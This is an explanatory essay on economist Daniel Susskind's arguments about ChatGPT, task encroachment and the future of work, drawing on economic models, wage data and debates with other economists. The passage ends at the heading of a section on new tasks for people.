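# Daniel Susskind on ChatGPT, generative AI and the future of work

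## What had Susskind argued before ChatGPT, and do language models bear him out?

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who studies how technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes work. He once worked in the British government, in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Policy Unit in Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. He is now a research professor at King's College London and professor of business at Gresham College, which gives free public lectures in London. He set out his view in two books before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: *The Future of the Professions* (2015), written with his father Richard Susskind, and *A World Without Work* (2020). ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text. It can draft a contract or discuss symptoms, so it bears directly on the claims in both books.

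### Two futures for the professions

In *The Future of the Professions*, a summary of their 2015 book for the American Philosophical Society, Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue that professions exist because no one can know everything. People who fall ill or get sued need expertise they lack. Under what the Susskinds call a "grand bargain", society gives doctors, lawyers and others the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and in return they look after a body of knowledge and apply it for everyone else. The Susskinds thought the bargain was failing because most people could not afford a first-rate professional and the professions still shared their knowledge in old-fashioned ways, even where alternatives existed.

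The Susskinds saw two possible futures. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the other, machines gradually take over the work, either alone or used by "people who look quite unlike doctors and lawyers". They expected to see both for some time and the second to dominate in the long run, but they did not say when that would happen.

Human experts could remain despite the takeover. The Susskinds described six ways of supplying expertise, ranging from professionals who find clients through online platforms, to nurses who diagnose with software, to machines that give advice with no human expert involved. They predicted that professionals would face redeployment in the medium run rather than mass unemployment, and they listed 13 new roles, including knowledge engineer and process analyst. But they wondered whether people set in older habits would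 manage the change.

*A World Without Work* extended the argument from the professions to the whole economy. Susskind argued that machines would do more and more, that demand for human work would slowly wither, and that eventually there would not be enough well-paid work for everyone who wanted it. He expected people to still be doing some tasks even at the end of this century.

### Tasks and the two effects of a machine

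Both books divide jobs into tasks, or separate activities. The Susskinds argue that machines take over these tasks one at a time, changing a worker's job rather than replacing the worker all at once. When *The Economist* reviewed the 2015 book, it printed a picture of a robot with a lawyer's wig and a doctor's stethoscope, which the Susskinds used as an example of what they did not mean.

A machine that enters a job affects the demand for human work in two ways. The substituting effect lowers demand by displacing people from a task, and the complementing effect raises demand for people at tasks that machines have not taken over. In a 2025 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, Susskind illustrated the complementing effect with the cash machine. It took over the bank teller's most visible task, yet the number of tellers in the United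 States rose because tellers moved on to financial advice and the economy grew. He also gave a case in which the complementing effect comes to benefit a machine instead of a person. Satellite navigation makes a human driver more productive, but once the car drives itself, the same system makes the car more productive and the driver gains nothing.

In the same interview he said that technologists saw displacement but overlooked the complementing effect. Economists understood that effect but, from about 2010, when he began studying the subject, kept underestimating what machines could do. According to the summary of his lecture *The Economics of Work and Technology* (2025), the popular fears of past centuries proved wrong because people overlooked the complementing effect.

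So to justify his own pessimism, Susskind has to do more than list tasks that machines have learned. Displaced workers have always found other tasks to move to. He has to show that the range of these tasks is shrinking, and most economists had a theory that a large share of them were safe from automation.

### Why economists thought tacit knowledge was safe

The theory comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them in code. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is a routine task. They took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists call this kind of knowledge tacit. For example, most adults can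 steer a car through city traffic or read a scrawled check but cannot explain how they do it.

The model that they built on this distinction shows both of Susskind's effects in one line. Output $Q$ depends on routine labor $L_R$, nonroutine labor $L_N$ and computer capital $C$:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

The production function adds computers and routine workers together as perfect substitutes, so when computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work has to fall with their price. An extra unit of nonroutine labor adds $\beta\left(\frac{L_R + C}{L_N}\right)^{1-\beta}$ to output. This amount rises as firms install more computers, so cheaper computing helps nonroutine workers.

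American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model well. Rapidly computerizing industries shifted from routine work toward nonroutine analysis and communication, and the model could explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates after 1970. But the model is reassuring about the future only if $C$ appears in just one place. If a machine term were also added to $L_N$, nonroutine wages would face the same pressure.

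### Susskind's objection

As Susskind reconstructs it, the economists' reasoning is that a doctor cannot state the rules by which she makes a diagnosis, and a programmer would need those rules to make a machine diagnose, so no one can write the program and diagnosis is safe from automation. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, accepts the claim about the doctor but rejects the one about the programmer, because a machine can use any set of rules that gets the task done, and the rules people follow are only a few of those that would work.

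He thinks the economists inherited their mistake from an earlier generation of AI. Researchers in the 1980s built "expert systems" by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into rules. Richard Susskind and the Oxford lawyer Phillip Capper built one, released in 1988, that told users whether a British statute on latent damage applied to them and when it was too late to sue. The two Susskinds later called this mistake the AI Fallacy, the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. Daniel Susskind uses the term "Pragmatist Revolution" for the field's move from copying experts to using whatever method works.

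He dates it to 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In the lecture *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he compares the machine's 330 million moves a second with the 110 or so that Kasparov could consider on a turn. Because one figure is per second and the other per turn, the real gap is wider. Kasparov put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million moves a second, but the argument holds with either figure. Deep Blue won even though Kasparov could not have explained his intuition to a programmer. Susskind's next case is ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs. In 2015 the winning system was right 96 percent of the time and beat humans for the first time, and by 2017 the best system had reached 98 percent. These programs found statistical patterns in millions of labeled pictures, and their designers did not try to imitate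 human sight.

Medical diagnosis is the case that matters most for the professions. A team at Stanford built a system that judges from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is cancerous, by comparing it with patterns in 129,450 earlier cases. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, reports that it matched 21 leading dermatologists. He adds that some of the training photographs contained a ruler. Doctors are more likely to measure a mark that worries them, so the system may have learned in part to detect rulers. This supports his point about method, since no dermatologist reasons from the ruler. But a rule no human would use can also be a bad one, and high accuracy on a test set may hide this.

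Professionals tend to reply that their work takes judgment. The Susskinds answered that clients want judgment because they are uncertain, so the useful question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person can. They thought that in many cases it could.

The 2003 paper is more careful than the version Susskind attacks. Autor and his colleagues wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" and mentioned neural networks in a footnote. They also called it a fallacy to suppose that a computer must reproduce every function of the worker it replaces, giving the example of a cash machine, which does not make polite conversation. That example concedes less than it seems to, because a cash machine leaves part of the teller's job undone, while Deep Blue does the chess player's whole task by other means. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the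 Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, acknowledges the hedges and separates a weak reading of the theory, on which machines are better at routine tasks, from a strong one, on which they cannot do nonroutine tasks at all. He criticises the strong reading because, he says, most of the formal models use it, and his examples do not refute the weak one.

Some of those examples are also weaker than they look. He counts driving as automated two years after the 2003 paper, but grants in a footnote that the cars of that time had a low level of autonomy. In 2021 he still conceded that no driverless car could function without some human attention. He cites 100,000 restaurant tablets against the claim that machines cannot take orders and wait on tables, but the tablets don't carry plates, and customers have to enter their own orders. "Can be automated" can refer to a demonstration, a partial product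 or a finished service, and years can pass between them. By January 2026, though, he could say that driverless cars were on the roads in various parts of the world.

### Where he places ChatGPT

Susskind began discussing the new systems soon after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2023 he spoke about AI and jobs on the Academy of Social Sciences' *Will Artificial Intelligence see us lose our jobs?* (2023), and a month later, in an interview with the International Monetary Fund, *Daniel Susskind* (2023), he argued for technologies that complement workers. By October 2025 he was applying the AI Fallacy to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. UNLEASH's *There are going to be lots of jobs for people to do* (2025) reports that, in a speech to a conference of personnel managers, he warned white-collar workers against relying on their creativity, judgment and empathy, and spoke of "increasingly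 capable non-thinking machines".

Susskind makes his argument most fully in the January 2026 lecture. He opens by noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine months and Instagram two years. He says recent advances are "best understood as the latest chapter in a much longer story", in which machines have "gradually, but relentlessly" taken on tasks that people thought only humans could perform. He calls this process task encroachment, and advises economists to stop trying to define the limits of what machines can do and start by assuming that encroachment will continue.

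Susskind says bluntly that the economists were wrong and calls them "old-fashioned purists", but he does not say that ChatGPT proved him right. His counterexamples are driving, diagnosis and identifying a bird, all of which he was already using years before ChatGPT. The written text of the lecture does not separately argue that a language model works in the pragmatist way. It places ChatGPT in a sequence after Deep Blue and ImageNet and leaves the listener to infer the connection.

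### Do language models fit the story?

The evidence now strongly supports the plainest version of Susskind's claim, that tasks resting on tacit knowledge were never safe from automation. In their 2003 paper, Autor and colleagues noted that very few computer technologies could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who had written in 1999 that idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences derailed the language programs of the day. Language models handle all of these in ordinary use, without anyone first having to write down the rules for reading a metaphor.

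This is a better test of the Susskinds' argument than the skin photographs were. Sorting pictures into two piles is a narrow skill, while putting together an argument for an unfamiliar case is much closer to what a lawyer would mean by judgment. But clients pay for sound advice, and a persuasive argument isn't necessarily that.

David Autor, the economist most closely identified with the routine/nonroutine distinction, has also changed his view on this point. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), he wrote that earlier computing excelled at routine procedure and failed at tacit knowledge, and that AI's capabilities are "precisely the inverse". Susskind had noticed the same reversal in the revised version of his 2017 paper, where he cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less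 than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. People cannot state the rules they follow in such tasks.

Why machines can perform such tasks is a separate dispute, and language models are a harder case for Susskind than Deep Blue was. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) offered a rival explanation, that machines learn from human examples and so infer the rules people follow but cannot state. On that account, Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge still correctly identifies what made these tasks hard to automate, and engineers have found a way to overcome the difficulty. Autor's teaching slides of March 2026, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), still use the distinction to separate AI from traditional computing.

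Autor's description fits a language model very well. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, nearly all of it by people explaining, arguing or diagnosing. The model therefore starts by learning to imitate people, whereas Deep Blue had no need to imitate Kasparov.

Susskind can reply that he is talking about how engineers work. Nobody at OpenAI interviewed lawyers and coded their answers, and users judge the result by how good the draft is. In that sense language models are plainly pragmatist, but Autor need not disagree, because a machine that infers tacit rules from data is pragmatist too. To disagree with Autor, Susskind needs the stronger claim that the machine's rules differ from ours, and he has held it with varying firmness. The April 2018 version of his paper allows that both explanations may be true. The June version calls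 Autor's "mistaken" and describes rules that "on inspection, do not resemble the rules that human beings follow at all". By 2021 he was again allowing that some of the rules a system finds may be ones that doctors use but cannot put into words. The June version is also inconsistent, because it describes modern systems as opaque, and no one can tell by inspection that rules are different if no one can read them.

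The best evidence for his side is a game of Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where human experts had long held that one should not play. It won, and players revised their rule. The case is relevant to language models because this version of AlphaGo had learned from 30 million moves by human experts, unlike its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. So a system can start from human examples and still do something no human would have done. Developers also train language models further by rewarding correct answers, however the model reaches them, and this is much closer to AlphaGo than to imitation. Current models probably contain both kinds of rule, in proportions that nobody has measured.

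The distinction makes no practical difference to a worker who loses a task, but it affects how far encroachment goes. If machines only recover what experts tacitly know, they should be weakest where few records of good human work exist, and people could plan around that. This limit does not apply if machines find rules of their own.

### Could anything refute him?

In place of the 2003 theory, Susskind argues that machines substitute for workers at "routinisable" tasks and complement them at the rest. A task is routinisable if someone can compose a routine that lets a machine perform it, and the set of such tasks changes over time. This theory seems hard to disprove, because whatever a machine learns to do counts as routinisable, and whatever it cannot do may become so later. Autor, Levy and Murnane named particular tasks as hard to automate, so Susskind could show that machines had since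 learned to do some of them. His own theory sets no limit or date for machines' encroachment on human work, so it is compatible with a decade of either slow or fast automation.

The fairest defense of Susskind is that he offers encroachment as a starting assumption, which can be judged by how well it has worked. Since 2003 it has worked better than any fixed line between human and machine tasks. In the 2021 chapter he also favors economic models that use data to locate the moving boundary between those tasks, and evidence can show those models to be wrong. But a law student can't use the assumption alone to predict which of her future tasks machines will take over first, or when.

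Susskind's prediction about the professions is more substantive, and a machine's success at professional tasks is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In his own example of bank tellers, machines took over the tellers' central task, yet the number of tellers grew. A program that assesses a photograph of a patient's skin does not treat the patient or bear responsibility for a mistake. The grand bargain also governs who may provide a service, so the law may still require a doctor's signature even if a machine outscores every doctor.

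Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, accepts much the same facts about machines but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that AI could restore middle-class jobs by letting more workers take on decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and professors. He calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". The Susskinds had described the same arrangement in their example of a nurse with diagnostic software, but counted it as a threat to traditional professionals. The two accounts are compatible, since doctors would lose their monopoly while nurses gained better work. If that is what dismantling a profession means, the evidence for it would be changes in licensing rules, in who signs the prescription and in who gets paid. Accuracy scores can show only that the change has become possible. The Susskinds partly concede this when they deny being technological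 determinists and say that the use of technology in the professions is largely in our own hands, a view that is hard to reconcile with confidence that the takeover will dominate.

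## How soon does he expect labor markets to change, and in what way?

Susskind gives the order of changes more readily than their dates. In three Gresham lectures between September 2025 and April 2026, he set out three stages. AI is already changing what jobs are like. For the next five to ten years, he expects there to be enough work, but many people will be unable or unwilling to take it up. Later in the century, there may not be enough paid work for everyone.

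### What the Luddites got right

Susskind (2025), in *Automation Anxiety*, looks back at the Luddites, who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution because they feared automation would destroy jobs. They were wrong about jobs, because new technology never caused lasting mass unemployment in Britain between 1760 and 1900, though the unemployment rate rose and fell. He still thinks they had good reason to complain. Pay suffered even though productivity rose, and the quality of work declined. Skilled crafts such as hand weaving became low-skilled labor and lost their status, while a few businessmen gained enormous wealth and political power.

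He sees a similar pattern now. In September 2025 he found few signs that AI was having a dramatic effect on the number of jobs, and unemployment was at record lows in many places. But he did see signs that AI was changing the nature of jobs, which he thinks people overlook when they ask only whether a robot will take their job.

The published summary of the lecture gives no current figures on pay or status, but *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) provides some. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and identified those most exposed to AI from records of how people use the AI model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent, with no detectable effect on employment. This closely matches Susskind's distinction between the number of jobs and their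 nature.

The details fit less well with AI as the cause. The drop was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect, but one would expect AI to affect analysts and programmers before waiters. Any other shock that hit the exposed occupations after 2023 would also look like an effect of AI in this kind of comparison.

Young graduates are a clearer case. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they shifted into lower-paying sectors. Susskind's distinction becomes harder to draw here, because a graduate who can't find a job in her field and takes a worse one still counts as employed. A shortage of jobs in one occupation can therefore show up in national figures as a decline in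 job quality.

### Work that people cannot or will not take

In *Work, Out of Reach*, Susskind (2026) expects the main problem of the next five to ten years to be frictional technological unemployment, in which there is enough work but some people cannot or will not take it up. He attributes this friction to mismatches of skills, place and identity. He contrasts frictional unemployment with structural technological unemployment, in which there is not enough paid work for everyone, though he grants that the distinction means little to someone out of work.

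The skills mismatch is the familiar one. When machines drove British workers off the land, they could learn factory work fairly easily because it was still manual. Later moves to new kinds of work required more schooling, and then a degree. Susskind thinks education levels cannot rise much further, since it is very hard to get more than 90 percent of people through secondary school or more than 50 percent through university. Meanwhile, job requirements keep rising. In the United States, the pay gap between postgraduates and workers with only a college degree has grown steadily for decades.

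McKinsey's forecast looks much like his frictional stage. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Yet they estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. They add that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, which someone may lack even if they know how to do the work.

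Susskind illustrates the place mismatch by comparing the American Rust Belt with Silicon Valley. Between 2000 and 2010, Detroit, Cleveland, Pittsburgh and other old manufacturing cities lost up to a quarter of their population as technology pushed their industries into decline. Meanwhile, technology was making Silicon Valley rich. Moving to a thriving city pays less than it once did. In the 1950s, both high-skilled and low-skilled workers earned more in denser places. By about 2015, only high-skilled workers did, so a displaced factory worker who moves to one may find higher rents and much the same pay.

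Susskind considers the identity mismatch the most neglected of the three. Some people stay out of work because the available jobs clash with their idea of who they are. His main example is South Korea, where almost 60 percent of the unemployed in 2024 had a degree, nearly twice the American share. He believes these graduates are holding out for jobs with better pay, status and security. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because a country with more graduates also tends to have more unemployed graduates. The example also doesn't involve workers displaced by machines.

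His American example is more closely related to automation. Some men who lost manufacturing jobs would reportedly rather not work than go into nursing or preschool teaching, which are hard to automate and where more than 90 percent of workers are women. Recruiters have tried to attract these men by showing them male nurses. Susskind cites a study in which information about the share of men in a job did not affect men's applications, but a higher expected reward for ability did. He takes this to mean that men respond when they hear the work is hard.

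A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) report on for the news site Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is only a possible cause, according to the study.

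The growth elsewhere fits Susskind's frictional stage. But the report is weak evidence about AI. By April 2023, companies had had less than five months since ChatGPT's release to reorganize around it, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

Susskind's three mismatches explain the missing hires less well than they explain the overall totals. A computer science graduate may have the training that employers asked for when she enrolled, live in the right city and badly want the job. Susskind could say that her skills no longer match the jobs that are growing, such as healthcare and construction. But to her, this looks like a shortage of the work she trained for, and if the same thing happened in enough occupations, the problem would no longer be friction.

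### Why a better machine can stand idle

Employers often leave capable machines unused. In *What will remain for people to do* (2025), Susskind gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people. Few customers want one, because a human cleaner is so much cheaper. If a robot costs $r$ an hour and folds $m$ shirts in that time, while a cleaner earns $w$ and folds $h$, the robot saves money only when

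$$\frac{r}{m} < \frac{w}{h}.$$

A robot that works twice as fast as the cleaner but costs three times as much per hour therefore stays idle. This is one reason a successful demonstration is a poor guide to when jobs will change. It also means a fall in the robot's price could displace the cleaner even if robots became no more capable.

The example suits robots better than language models, which need no expensive body. Gus Docker, who interviewed Susskind for the Future of Life Institute, said economists complain that AI researchers underestimate how long companies take to adopt a new technology. But a program that writes code, he added, is ready for use almost as soon as it exists. Susskind agreed with the economists about the delay and pointed to the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, the power loom and other machines arrived around 1780, but it took many decades for them to show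 up in productivity statistics. He did not address coding, where the comparison is least convincing.

Susskind was conciliatory about the wider disagreement between the two camps, saying that each had since learned a lot about what it used to miss. He thought mass unemployment was unlikely in the short run and expected the quality of work to change before the quantity.

Cost and slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Its main example is radiology. Ten years earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. The American regulator has now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has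 risen and they are in short supply.

An aging population accounts for part of that. The rest has to do with how tasks are combined into jobs. Radiologists also check a scan against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain the result and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whom the article quotes, argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together. This is a problem for Susskind's method, which is to break jobs into separate tasks. If the tasks can't be separated in practice, a list of what machines can do will overstate how much work they are about to take over. He would presumably answer that the bundles also get smaller.

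### The exchange with Acemoglu

Susskind debated the timing with Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in April 2024. In the transcript of Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Acemoglu said he did not expect "massive effects within two years". He thought that AI might make a small minority of workers about 5 percent more productive, and that the effects on people at the bottom of the labor market would be "much more of a slow burn". He said fewer than 2 percent of American firms were investing in AI at the time.

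The two years have passed, and he was right about total employment. He was less accurate about who would be affected first, if the Census Bureau's figures for new graduates reflect the effects of AI.

Susskind and Acemoglu barely disagreed on timing. Susskind also said that the challenge for now was frictional, and that a shortage of work was possible only later in the century. They differed over how much anyone can steer AI's effect on the labor market. Acemoglu called that effect "an underdetermined question", because companies can use the technology to replace workers or to give them better information and new tasks. He complained that most of the money was going into replacing workers.

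Susskind was sympathetic but doubted that designers could tell in advance which kind of technology they were building. A program meant to help a doctor judge whether a freckle is cancerous might become so good that the doctor only gets in the way. He also doubted that governments would do enough, since they had known for decades how to encourage green technology and many people thought they had done too little. Acemoglu found the same example encouraging, because he thought the climate would be in a much worse state without the money that did go into solar and wind power. He expected mistakes but said he would welcome them.

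If Acemoglu is right, governments can delay a shortage of work by changing which technologies companies have an incentive to build. Susskind thinks they can try, but that a tool designed to help workers may end up replacing them anyway.

### How demand could wither

Until now, machines have created enough demand for human work elsewhere to make up for the tasks they took over. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture that shares its title with his 2020 book, Susskind (2026) divides this complementing effect into three parts and explains how it could fail.

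He calls the first the productivity effect, in which a machine makes people better at the tasks they still do. He warns that machines can improve until a human partner has nothing to add, as happened in chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov took comfort in the idea that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone, and in an open online tournament in 2005 such teams did beat the strongest machines. Then in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing one.

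The second is the bigger pie effect. Technology makes a country richer, so people spend more, which creates work producing what they buy. But machines may do that work instead of people. British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British factories produce about 150 percent more than in 1948 with 40 percent of the workers.

Under the third, the changing pie effect, people spend their money on new things, which creates new tasks. Nobody in the 1780s could have foreseen that a national health service would employ more people than there were men working on the farms around them. Susskind accepts that the future will bring equally unimaginable products, but sees no guarantee that people will make them. He cites a finding that industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a percent of American employment.

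All three effects depend on people staying better placed than machines to do the work that new demand creates. As machines take over more tasks, people are left with fewer, and nothing ensures enough demand for those tasks to keep everyone in well-paid work. Susskind says that the world of work would then end "not with a bang, but with a withering". The phrase echoes a heading in Macmillan's extract from his 2020 book.

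The argument is sound as a description of what could happen, but his evidence that it has begun is weak. The farm and factory workers whom machines displaced found jobs in other sectors, and he concedes that the examples cover only small parts of the economy. The low figure for new industries is also less worrying than it sounds, because old industries can create plenty of new work. Healthcare, for example, is among the sectors where McKinsey expects much of the growth. Chess is a single task with fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is very different from a radiologist's daily work.

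Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees with much of this account of the pace but rejects its conclusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July that AI could transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did and that future jobs would look radically different. But he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his framework, inventions affect the economy only through a longer process in which people turn them into products and adapt to them.

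Susskind could accept all that. But Narayanan expects AI to amplify what people can do, and he ended with a vision of human and machine "co-superintelligence", which is close to the partnership that Kasparov hoped for. He and Susskind disagree mainly about whether such partnerships will last, and a slow start is compatible with either view. Narayanan also allows that his framework might no longer apply after some future break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

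### What he makes of the companies' forecasts

In his 2025 paper Susskind quotes the heads of three AI companies on when machines might be able to outperform people at almost every cognitive task. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought such machines were "maybe within a decade away", Sam Altman of OpenAI said "a few thousand days" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "as early as 2026". Susskind discounts these forecasts because the companies have a strong financial interest in talking up their products.

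But he does not dismiss them, and he gives three reasons in the April lecture. Investment in the technology this year will be about twice the cost of the entire ten-year program to put a man on the Moon. Talented people are pouring into the field, and by 2022 computer science accounted for about as many American bachelor's degrees as all the humanities combined. And the systems are improving so fast that researchers struggle to write tests hard enough to measure them. The money and talent show only how hard people are trying. The progress is better evidence, though so far only of what the machines can do and not of their effect on jobs.

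In the written version of the April lecture, Susskind says the companies expect machines to outperform people at every economically useful task within five to ten years. He expects friction to be the main problem over the same period, so the two timelines are in tension. If the companies are right, machines could reach that point just as his frictional stage ends. Employers would then have to be slow to adopt the machines to delay the next stage, structural unemployment, and he never estimates how long that delay would be. He gives no date for that stage and calls it possible but not inevitable.

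He does say that more economists now take the scenario seriously. In the lecture he mentions a February 2026 article by David Autor, Anton Korinek and Natasha Sarin about what happens if labor becomes unnecessary, and his reading list includes a working paper by Ezra Karger and colleagues on forecasting AI's economic effects. But he also shows a chart of economists' scenarios for income per person, which range from steady growth to unimaginable wealth to human extinction. His reluctance to name a year is reasonable given how widely these scenarios differ.

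He told the Brookings audience in 2024 that the problem was frictional for now, and he said it again in 2026 after two years of rapid progress in AI. If he keeps moving the horizon forward, his forecast can never be proved wrong. But counted from February 2026, his five to ten years run to at least 2031, so that version of the forecast can be checked.

Even a partial version of this scenario would matter. At Brookings, Susskind pointed out that unemployment of 20 or 25 percent has been enough in the past to threaten the social order, and according to Chicago Booth Review, Amodei has said that AI could push the rate to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. But a high rate alone would not show which stage had arrived, because in the frictional stage employers would still be advertising jobs they could not fill. Susskind would have been too optimistic if, before 2031, unemployment climbed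 while vacancies disappeared across the whole economy, and no ordinary recession explained it.

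## What paid work would be left if machines did everything better?

Susskind does not expect paid work to disappear even if the AI companies' forecasts come true. His paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on April 7, 2025, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people. He asks what people would still do for pay in such a world, and finds three limits to automation. General equilibrium limits come from prices, because a machine that is better at everything may still be worth more in some uses than in others. Preference limits exist where customers want a person to do the work, and moral limits exist where people think a person should do it. He then looks for weaknesses in each limit.

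### Comparative advantage

Susskind asks readers to imagine that Lionel Messi, the best footballer in the world, is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would cost him a footballer's income, while an ordinary knitter gives up almost nothing by knitting instead of playing football. Economists say that Messi has the absolute advantage in both activities but a comparative advantage only in football. They use the same idea to explain why the United States might gain by making robots and buying rice from Vietnam, even if it were better at producing both. In a world with AGI, machines are in Messi's position and people are in the knitter's.

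Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B, and a person can make 1 unit of either. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Susskind's. Each unit of B the machine makes means 10 fewer units of A, compared with only 1 fewer if the person makes it. So the person should make B, even though the machine makes it ten times faster.

If the machine rents for £50 an hour, a machine-made B costs £5, and no employer will pay a person more than £5 for the hour it takes her to make one. If the rent drops to £5, the most she can earn drops to 50p. With $R$ for the machine's hourly rent and $w$ for her wage,

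$$w \le \frac{R}{10}.$$

This is less bad than it looks, because machine-made goods get cheaper too. An hour's pay at the ceiling buys one B or ten A at either rent. She can afford less only of things that machines do not make cheaper, such as housing. At £5 an hour, she must work 20 hours a week to pay for a room that costs £100 a week. At 50p an hour, she would have to work 200 hours, more than the 168 in a week.

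The Messi story obscures this problem because there is only one Messi, so he has to choose between football and knitting. But the owner of a capable machine can buy a second one, and the more machines there are, the less an hour of machine time is worth. Susskind acknowledges that although comparative advantage gives people something to do, it does not ensure a wage they can live on.

### How far could wages fall?

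He calls the economic literature on this question inconclusive, though his own models are bleak. He showed how wages could fall to zero in his doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (2016), and Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, sets out a version in which every good requires two tasks. "Traditional" capital, meaning machines that cannot do what workers do, performs one of them. Either workers or "advanced" capital, meaning machines that can, perform the other:

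$$x = (a_A K_A + a_H L)^{\psi}\,(a_K K)^{1-\psi}.$$

Here $x$ is the output of a good, $K_A$ is advanced capital, $L$ is labor, $K$ is traditional capital, each $a$ is a productivity, and $\psi$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the task that workers and advanced machines compete for. Susskind adds a machine that competes with nonroutine workers, who had no such competitor in the 2003 model of Autor and colleagues.

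He lines up the goods from simple to complex, and people have the comparative advantage in the complex ones. If advanced machines make a share $\bar{i}$ of all goods and total income is $Y$, workers together earn

$$wL = \psi\,(1-\bar{i})\,Y.$$

As advanced machines improve and their owners accumulate more of them, $\bar{i}$ rises toward 1. Workers produce a shrinking set of complex goods, and the wage falls toward zero while the economy keeps growing. Susskind calls this result "remorselessly pessimistic". He argues for the end point mathematically but has to simulate the path toward it, and he notes that the simulation is not robust to all parameter values.

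In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gets a milder result from similar assumptions. He measures work by the compute, or computing resources, that a machine would need to do it. In his model, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the compute needed to replace her in the task where that takes the most compute. This generalises the £5 ceiling. He expects AGI to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as energy and logistics. Hospitality and live performance might stay with people because automating them would not be worth the compute, but they would pay less than the ceiling.

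Labor's share of income still falls toward zero in this model, since compute keeps growing and the workforce does not. Yet total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI, produce as they did before and earn their old wages, so workers as a whole cannot earn less than that. Individuals can still lose, especially those whose rare skills earned them high pay. If scarce compute is holding automation back, people move out of automated tasks gradually, but if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a worker's pay drops abruptly when her last task becomes automatable.

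The guarantee also fails if production needs some other scarce resource, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. This exception explains much of the difference between the two models. In Susskind's model, every good needs traditional capital, which is fixed in supply and earns its owners a rising return. Workers who withdrew to a zone would have to pay that return too, so traditional capital would affect them as housing affects the worker earning 50p. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. But that sum could rise while wages fall, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

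### New tasks for people

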